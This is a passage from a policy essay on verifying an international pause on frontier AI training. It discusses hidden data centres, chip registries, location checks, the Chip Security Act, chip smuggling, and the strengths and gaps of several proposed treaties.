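An owner trying to hide chips can put them in a factory that already uses a lot of power, generate electricity on site, or build in a mine. Koopmanschap and Barten rate satellites, aircraft and power records as only partly effective against a deliberately hidden site of 100,000 H100-equivalents, and as ineffective at 10,000 or below. They still think hiding 100,000 would be difficult. Vibration sensors can help detect underground sites, but they have to be nearby, so they are better for confirming a suspicion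 than for searching a country.

Putting a data centre on the seabed would make things harder for both the evading state and the inspectors. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, examined whether a state could train a frontier model on 100,000 H100-equivalents under water. They estimate that the cluster would need 75 to 100 sealed pods and 150 to 200 megawatts. Existing undersea cables can carry that much power, and seawater would cool the chips.

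Repairs are the main obstacle to running a large AI cluster under water. When Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s, unexpected failures interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 would have an interruption about every half hour. Technicians often fix such faults by unplugging a part or cleaning a cable. Under water, the operator would need many spare parts and connections already in place.

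Once the pods were running, however, outsiders would struggle to find them. Currents would usually spread the heat too thinly for satellites to detect. Underwater microphones would probably have to be within 5 to 20 km, which often means inside the host's territorial waters, and they would pick up a hum much like that of a wind farm or a pumping station. Surveillance works better during construction, because only about 60 ships lay undersea cables and perhaps 20 to 30 can handle large power cables. Teague and colleagues conclude that a state would find it easier to evade a treaty with a mine or a disguised industrial building, where staff can repair the equipment and trucks can deliver it without attracting attention.

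### From 20.2 million chips to one hidden cluster

Even if data centres can stay hidden, a verifier can still try to estimate how many chips are available to fill them. Koopmanschap and Barten do this using Epoch AI's estimates of who owns the world's frontier AI chips.

| Group | Chips |
|---|---|
| Produced worldwide | 20.2 million |
| Traced to a named company | 15.7 million |
| Attributed to China, but not to a company | 1.12 million |
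| Other owners, some small and some unknown | 3.36 million |

About 4.5 million chips therefore have no named owner. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace all but roughly a million of them, and they treat that remainder as a rough upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

The bound of "roughly a million" is a guess, because it does not rest on a calculation of how many of the 4.5 million chips further work would trace. The production total is also an estimate, and a 5 percent error in it would by itself amount to a million chips.

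The bigger problem is that a verifier can know who owns a chip without knowing where it is. Epoch AI had matched only 15 percent of the chips, about 3 million, to identified buildings, although it was looking only for large sites. A paused developer would probably fill a hidden data centre with chips it had bought openly, which would all be among the 15.7 million counted as traced. The bound might hold for an unknown evader, but not for Google or Microsoft unless somebody checks that their chips are where the companies say they are.

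In another respect the bound is too high, because no single evader is likely to collect nearly every missing chip, and many of those chips probably belong to universities and small companies with nothing to hide. But a cluster of 100,000 chips would need only 10 percent of a million untraced chips, or about 2 percent of 4.5 million.

### A registry from factory to scrapping

A chip registry would replace these estimates with a count. It would follow each chip through four stages:

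1. The manufacturer gives the chip a unique identifier and reports it. This is feasible because TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, makes almost all advanced AI chips, and only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory they need.
2. The seller and the buyer both report each sale, and the owner reports each move. If their reports don't match, the verifier investigates.
3. Inspectors visit sites and compare a random sample of chips with the records.
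4. When a chip reaches the end of its life, the owner hands it over or destroys it in front of a witness.

Disposal, the last stage, is easy to neglect. If owners reported 2 percent of the 15.7 million traced chips as scrapped each year, that would be 314,000 chips, enough for three clusters of 100,000. Without checks on these reports, any chips falsely listed as scrapped would drop out of the registry and could be used untracked.

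*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* considers a chip registry achievable with engineering work and no fundamental research. One unsolved problem is how to stop an owner from copying one chip's identifier onto another. Engineers may be able to identify each chip by its tiny manufacturing differences, but that needs more testing.

A registry can include chips that are already installed, but only if owners declare them and inspectors count them. If an owner leaves 10,000 chips off its first declaration, the registry will show nothing missing afterwards. Sales records from Nvidia and the server makers could reveal some of these omissions. No government is known to run such a registry, although American export rules now require some companies to report shipments.

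### Checking a chip's location by signal delay

A chip can also help to show where it is. A trusted server sends it a random number, the chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it, and the server times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, the reply time limits how far away the chip can be:

d ≤ 150t

Here d is the distance in kilometres and t is the round-trip time in milliseconds. If a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip in 5 milliseconds, the chip is within 750 km. It cannot be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, because a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds. Replies to several servers narrow the area further. A slow reply doesn't prove that the chip is far away, since the network may just be busy.

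An owner could cheat by copying the key out of a chip and putting it in a computer near the server, so the method depends on how well the chip protects its key. The method also works only while the chip is connected. An evader would disconnect a hidden cluster, so the verifier has to treat any chip that stops replying as missing and investigate.

Location checks can work on many chips that are already installed. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) notes that developers have demonstrated them on Nvidia's H100, which already has hardware for protecting keys. Many older chips lack this hardware. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that setting up and maintaining a network of several dozen servers for these checks would cost less than $1 million over several years.

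Nvidia has begun to use such a system. On 30 November 2026 it announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to install its Fleet Intelligence software. The software estimates a chip's location from signal delays and data about the servers, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the software already monitors more than 100,000 chips and that Nvidia will also keep visiting customers after delivery.

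That is a start, but 100,000 chips are only about 0.5 percent of the 20.2 million. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that the requirement does not cover American neoclouds and that Nvidia gave no date for it to take effect. It also cites an estimate by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, that such checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. The checks can distinguish Malaysia from China, which is what export controls require, but a paused developer could move chips from a declared site to a hidden one across town without being detected.

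### The Chip Security Act

Congress is close to making some form of tracking compulsory. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee on 26 March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, approved adding it to the annual defence bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Scott was the last lawmaker who needed to agree. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the measure will probably become law, but as of 5 December it has not.

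The March version of the Chip Security Act, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. The department could choose location checks based on signal delay, but it could also accept periodic audits. An earlier text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), also allowed an American company that controls the chips to certify that none were missing.

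Rehman objects that "periodic" audits need not be unannounced, so an owner could prepare for them. This is a serious weakness, because the owner could move chips from a hidden cluster back to their declared site for the day of the count. That would be slow and conspicuous with thousands of servers, but not with a few dozen.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the bill, later said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that they could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not confirm this, but its November announcement makes the claim easier to believe.

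The bill's scope is the larger problem for a pause on American developers. The March text covers chips abroad, so it would not track chips that stayed in the United States. It would also not track chips already installed in a foreign data centre until someone moved them or transferred them to a new user.

### Licences that expire

Registries and location checks can reveal that a chip is missing, but they can't disable it. Under a time-limited licensing scheme, each chip would need a digital licence signed by an authority, and would shut down or slow to perhaps 1 percent of its normal speed when the licence expired. The owner would have to apply for each renewal, and the authority could refuse if the chip was not at its registered location.

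In one design, engineers would spread thousands of small security circuits across the chip, each able to disable an essential part of it. Ten thousand of these circuits, with 40,000 transistors each, would use about 0.5 percent of the transistors on an H100-sized chip. The permit could also run out after a fixed amount of computing instead of a fixed time.

At the training rate assumed earlier, 10,000 H100s with new 30-day permits could perform about 10^25 FLOP before the permits expired, enough to cross the EU's threshold. A cluster of 100,000 could do the same in three days. Short permits would prevent this, but law-abiding operators would then have to shut down their data centres whenever the licensing service failed.

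Such circuits can't be added to existing chips. A firmware update might impose a weaker form of licensing on some of them, but their owners would have to install it and might find a way to remove it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that secure on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take four more years before enough of the new chips were in use.

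No law requires expiring licences, and the Chip Security Act would not introduce them. According to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, the bill must not be interpreted as requiring a kill switch or a mechanism that disables a chip outside a permitted area. Many governments would also refuse to depend on hardware that the US government could turn off. Vietnam Star reported that China has objected even to tracking features. One proposed remedy would require several governments to approve a shutdown, but nobody has worked out the details.

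### How many chips escape control now

Smuggling gives a rough idea of how many chips can disappear from the records today, though outsiders know little about its scale. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000.

Criminal cases suggest similar quantities. In March 2026 the US Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to send $2.5 billion of AI chips to China, according to *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. Prosecutors indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro that month, apparently in the same case. Vietnam Star described separate investigations into rings that allegedly moved more than $160 million of Nvidia chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang,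 told senators on 3 December that smugglers were taking computers containing the company's chips into China.

The table compares these figures with a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents, the size Teague and colleagues used for a frontier run. It again assumes $50,000 per chip and counts every chip as one H100.

| Source of untracked chips | Approximate number | Share of a 100,000-chip cluster | Time to reach 10^25 FLOP together |
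|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged rings, $160 million | 3,200 | 3 percent | 3 months |
| March 2026 charges, $2.5 billion | 50,000 | 50 percent | 6 days |
| Think tank's middle estimate for 2024 | 140,000 | 140 percent | 2 days |
| Allegation about Megaspeed | 240,000 | 240 percent | Just over a day |
| Koopmanschap and Barten's untraced remainder | 1 million | 1,000 percent | 7 hours |

The second and fourth rows are based on allegations that no court has confirmed, and Megaspeed denies the one against it. The rows may overlap, so adding them together could count some chips twice. Each of the newest chips counts as about 2.5 H100s, so some of these totals would be larger in H100 equivalents.

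These chips also went to many different companies, so a developer that wanted 100,000 in one place would still have to collect them, connect them and supply the power. Some smuggled chips may be in large Chinese data centres that are easy to spot in satellite images. The figures therefore show that enough hardware for a frontier run can escape export controls within a year or so, but not that anyone has assembled it in secret. A run near 10^25 FLOP would need so few chips that a single successful smuggling ring could supply them.

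A registry would not fix this quickly, because it works best for new chips and old ones remain useful. Nvidia's A100, launched in 2020, has a little under a third of an H100's speed at 16-bit precision. About 32,000 A100s could do the work of 10,000 H100s, though they would use more power. As large companies replace such chips, they may sell them to smaller firms that keep worse records. Koopmanschap and Barten also do not count consumer graphics cards, so their remainder understates the hardware that an evader could use.

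Chips made outside the usual supply chain are even harder to count. Huawei has its Ascend chips made in China, so neither Nvidia's sales records nor TSMC's production records can show how many exist. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody can currently build a secret factory for frontier chips, because such factories are too large and complex. But the output of a known factory can still be secret. Foreign verifiers could estimate it from the factory's purchases of machines and memory, but to count the chips they would need inspectors inside, which would require China's consent.

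## Proposed verification regimes and the case against them

Chip records, ownership checks and inspections each cover only part of the problem, so several groups have proposed ways to combine them. Scher and colleagues did so in a draft treaty. Baker and colleagues designed six layers of checks that could support many different rules. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), by Harack, Trager and colleagues, examines which AI agreements states could verify. One of the AI Futures Project's two plans, by Lifland and colleagues, proposes rules for American companies. The other, *AI 2040* (2026), is a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

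### What the proposals would do about each route

The table applies the proposals' general rules to the five evasion routes, so several entries are inferences. The last column covers only the domestic plan.

| Route | Scher and colleagues | Baker and colleagues | Harack and colleagues | Lifland and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliates | Covered, because states must stop every entity in their jurisdiction | Leave open whom the rules bind | States answer to each other for their data centres | Covered if auditors count their chips |
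| Partners | Tight limit on further training of existing models | Check what a data centre trained, whoever supplied the methods | As for Baker and colleagues | American partners face the same limits |
| Rentals | Inspectors monitor the chips, whoever rents them | Operators account for all use of known data centres | Verification hardware in the data centre | Missed if the company hides the contract |
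| Foreign sites | Inspections in member states, no new chips for others | Need the host's consent, except for intelligence work | Need the host's consent, except for intelligence work | Outside the domestic plan |
| Distributed runs | Linked chips count as one cluster | Look for large hidden collections of chips | Cover small data centres as well as large ones | Caught if auditors count every site |

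The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues binds states, which avoids most arguments about corporate structure. A government would have to stop a spin-off or front company just as it would the original developer. But the draft does not define "jurisdiction", so it is unclear whether the United States would have to stop an American company's subsidiary in a country outside the treaty. A ban on assisting prohibited research partly fills this gap. It is meant to cover, for example, a company in one country that employs someone in a second to operate chips in a third, but the article on training runs has no such clause.

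The treaty is especially strict about partners. It would limit further training of any model that predates the agreement to 10^23 FLOP, a tenth of the limit for new models. In the earlier example, partner B needed about 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP to finish developer A's half-trained model, about 140 times that limit.

The main uncertainty in Lifland and colleagues' plan is who counts as an outside customer. A company that had to spend 70 percent of its compute on inference for outside customers could sell answers to a front company, which could use them to train another model. The invoices would look correct, so auditors would have to find out who owned the customer and what it did with the answers.

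For foreign sites, the weakest part of the treaty is its procedure for challenge inspections. A country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year, but only if the treaty's Executive Council agreed by consensus. The council's first members would be the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own sites. The country under inspection would also have to approve the inspectors. By contrast, countries have no right to refuse a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, as Scher (2026) points out in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, although no country has ever requested one.

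Small sites would also have time to break the rules before they had to be declared. The treaty's main text gives states 120 days to declare every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, but an appendix allows two years for those with fewer than 100. Scher and colleagues themselves estimate that 100 H100s could reach the treaty's training limit in 117 days. A slightly smaller cluster could therefore complete about six forbidden runs within the two years.

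Harack and colleagues deliberately assume a hard case, in which distributed training loses very little efficiency, algorithms improve quickly, and rules may have to cover secret military and intelligence work. A regime that works under those assumptions should also work if distributed training remains as inefficient as the simulations described earlier suggest.

*AI 2040* relies heavily on tracking chips. A summary, *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), puts the share of chips tracked through audited "whitesites" at 98.5 percent. That would leave about 300,000 of the 20.2 million chips estimated earlier untracked, enough for three clusters of 100,000. One evader probably would not hold them all, but in *Additional research for Plan A* the project's team acknowledges "substantial uncertainty" about covert projects.

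### Why combine several checks

No single check is reliable enough, so verifiers would use several and hope that an evader who gets past one will fail another. If n independent checks each have a yearly chance p of detecting a violation, the chance that at least one succeeds within t years is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^(nt)

If three independent checks each have a 30 percent chance of detecting a violation each year, the chance that at least one has detected it is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 percent, after one year and about 88 percent after two. The 30 percent is only an illustration, because nobody has measured the real rates.

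The formula fails if one deception can defeat several checks. Suppose verifiers compare a developer's job logs with its power readings, and also run an informant programme. An undeclared site would defeat both the log and power checks, because verifiers would have no logs or readings from it. The table compares this case with one in which the evader has a 50% chance of finding a deception that defeats all three checks.

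| Situation | One year | Two years | Five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three independent checks | 66 percent | 88 percent | 99.5 percent |
| One deception defeats two of the three | 30 percent | 51 percent | 83 percent |
| Even chance that one deception defeats all three | 33 percent | 44 percent | 50 percent |

In the last row, the chance of detection cannot exceed 50 percent, however long the verifier waits. Repeating the same checks doesn't help if the evader already knows how to pass them, but a different kind of check might.

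Baker and colleagues chose their six layers with this in mind. Three use hardware: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure quantities such as power use. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. Baker and colleagues call the layers "largely independent" and think each could verify compliance by itself if fully developed.

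That independence is most convincing at a declared data centre. An undeclared one would escape all three hardware layers, because nobody would have installed the devices or checked the chips. If each remaining layer still had a 30 percent chance of detecting it, the yearly chance of detection would fall from 88 percent to 66 percent. If the evader also employed only a small, loyal team, whistleblowing and interviews might fail too, leaving only intelligence work, with its 30 percent chance of detection.

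Yearly detection rates also overstate the chance of stopping a short run. If detection is equally likely at any time of year, three independent checks have about a 27 percent chance of catching the three-and-a-half-month run in the earlier example before it finishes. For a cluster of 10,000 H100s that needs three days to pass the treaty's limit, the chance is below 1 percent. Yearly rates therefore understate the value of checks that can detect preparations, such as chip purchases and construction.

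Adding checks also produces more false alarms. If each of three checks wrongly flagged 5 percent of sites a year, together they would flag about 14 percent. That would be nearly 190 of the 1,325 large data centres in the upper estimate given earlier, and the treaty allows only 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country. Verifiers would need to dismiss most alarms without an inspection, for example by asking the operator for records.

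### Which tools are ready

Scher's 2026 paper lists 28 mechanisms for verifying a ban on frontier AI research, many of which could also help enforce a limit on training. Eight are for detecting covert projects, 12 for monitoring declared organisations, five for checking how known chips are used, and three for keeping dangerous models and methods from spreading. The table combines assessments from Scher, Baker and colleagues, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*.

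| Tool | State in 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work | Usable now | A small or loyal team may keep the secret |
| Signed statements from several employees | Usable now | Competent evaders can arrange false ones |
| Cloud providers' billing records | Usable now | Each provider sees only its own customers |
| Software that recognises training | 95 percent accurate in cooperative tests | Nobody has tested it systematically against deliberate disguise |
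| AI review of a developer's code | Similar tools already look for bugs | The developer may trick the reviewing model or withhold code |
| Network taps and sensors | Need development | Evaders can probably get around current designs |
| Chips that count their own FLOP | No working prototype | Years of development, then years to replace old chips |

According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the tools that a treaty between rivals would most need are the least mature. Nvidia's H100 already has counters that record its operations, but engineers designed them to find faults, and the chip's owner can access them through the firmware. They might be good enough for a cooperative company, but a hostile government could easily tamper with them.

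Harack and colleagues also conclude that states could not verify compliance with rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. One of their schemes involves installing simple verification hardware in data centres and sending selected data to a separate facility that both sides have inspected and trust. Baker and colleagues found a plausible solution to every engineering problem they identified, but many of those solutions are only theoretical.

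Others see less need to wait. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that inspectors working inside labs and data centres could make an unapproved run extremely hard to hide, with methods already used in banks and nuclear power plants. Lifland and colleagues think the US government could make American companies slow down with almost no preparation.

These views conflict less than they appear to, because they concern different evaders. A government can send auditors into known companies at home and punish companies that lie. Human inspectors could also monitor declared sites abroad if the host country agreed. But they could not find a site the host was hiding, and Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem.

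Governments could begin the slower work of preparing verification measures before they agree on a pause. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination, according to IFP, a Washington think tank. IFP recommends that the US use its dialogue with China to prepare verification measures, which neither country would have to use immediately.

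### Is computing too general to govern?

Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance at Georgia Tech, has argued that AI is an outgrowth of ordinary computing. On this view, a government could control AI only by controlling chips, networks, data and software throughout the economy, which would place an enormous burden on people doing nothing dangerous.

The objection is strong against regulating every use of AI but weaker against limiting very large training runs, which need equipment that few people own. Scher and colleagues admit that no clear line separates AI chips from other advanced chips. Their treaty therefore relies mainly on a cluster's total capacity, and they set the limit high enough that an owner of a few old games consoles would not cross it by accident.

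Some harmless users would still face inspections. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that intelligence agencies and armed forces may own clusters above the limit that have nothing to do with AI. Mueller's objection would also be stronger if a dangerous model needed less hardware, because the rules would then have to cover many more ordinary computers.

### Secrets and inspections

An inspector who can confirm what a data centre is doing may also learn things its owner has good reason to protect. Few companies or governments would readily accept the treaty's terms. A developer would have to show officials all the code and data for any run above 10^22 FLOP, and American and Chinese inspectors would both have to be on site and give written approval.

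Scher and colleagues would restrict access to the data, log every use of it and forbid inspectors from taking storage devices away. An approved run could use only methods on an agreed list, which should leave fewer new techniques to steal. Scher's later paper suggests having an AI system review the code and report only possible violations. Both sides would have to trust that system and make sure the developer had not shown it a false version of the code.

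Sensitive sites are harder to verify. The treaty would give foreign inspectors less physical access to some of them and rely more on automated checks. That is a reasonable concession to military secrecy, but a state planning to cheat would probably choose such a site. Until the automated checks are reliable, the treaty cannot both protect military secrets at these sites and reliably verify compliance there.

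### When better algorithms shrink the run

Scher and colleagues use an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability threefold each year. If that rate holds, a training run of 10^22 FLOP would match today's 10^24 FLOP run in just over four years. An unregistered group of 16 H100s could complete the smaller run in under three weeks. A single breakthrough could bring that point sooner. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, alone cut the necessary compute roughly sevenfold.

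The treaty's restrictions on research would be difficult to verify, because useful experiments can be small. Scher cites a study which found that researchers had developed about half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing capacity than eight H100s. No known method could reliably find every group of chips that size.

Verifiers would have some advantages. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need more chips to test them. The people who can advance the frontier probably number in the thousands or tens of thousands, and most would not want to break the law. Scher guesses that a ban would cut research effort to 1 to 10 percent of its earlier level. If yearly progress, measured logarithmically, also fell to a tenth, the hundredfold reduction would take about 42 years instead of four.

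That calculation assumes human researchers remain necessary. Once AI systems can do the research, an evader needs only chips and a copy of a capable model, and there may be no employee to report the project. This is a serious weakness in any long pause that begins after such models exist. Scher proposes stopping their development or preventing their spread, but neither would help much against a state that already had one.

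### What happens after detection

Detection deters nobody if governments fail to respond, as they did when they learned of Germany's bases in the Soviet Union. To avoid that, the treaty would give an accused state 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. A cluster of 10,000 H100s could still pass the training limit before the explanation arrived.

The response could still come in time, because Scher and colleagues set the limit below the level they consider dangerous, and a much larger run would take weeks or months. If diplomacy and sanctions failed, the treaty would let members sabotage a project, seize chips or, as a last resort, attack a data centre. Any member could act on credible evidence without waiting for the council.

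This would frighten a small state, but it is much less clear that it would deter the United States or China, since each would have to believe the other would risk a war over a training run. Each could also veto a council finding that it was in violation. Scher and colleagues mention a less violent alternative, in which both countries install switches that let either shut down the other's clusters, but they leave it out of the draft.

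### Whether a pause is worth enforcing

Better verification tools could only partly settle the disagreement between Amodei and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Amodei, who in November called stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, favours pacing it, whereas Scher and colleagues at the institute want a halt that could last for decades.

Proponents of a pause argue that nobody knows how to make superintelligent AI safe, and that even a 10 percent chance of human extinction is unacceptable. They also think waiting would make a pause harder to enforce, because more chips would spread around the world and governments might build secret data centres. Once a dangerous model existed, verifiers would have to control its use as well as the training of new ones.

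Scher and colleagues accept that a halt would sacrifice useful AI, end the American lead and impose costs on industry, and that governments could abuse the surveillance it requires. They also concede that neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough in 2025 to agree to one. Amodei's claim that a pause is infeasible is therefore persuasive as a description of current politics, but much less so as a technical claim about large training runs at known sites, which inspectors could begin monitoring now.

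Pacing AI development still leaves open the question of how much risk to accept. In one option proposed by Lifland and colleagues, independent assessors would enforce a maximum level of risk, such as 1 percent existential risk per month. A company that stayed just under that limit for a year would impose a total existential risk of about 11 percent, slightly more than the level at which Scher and colleagues say development should stop.
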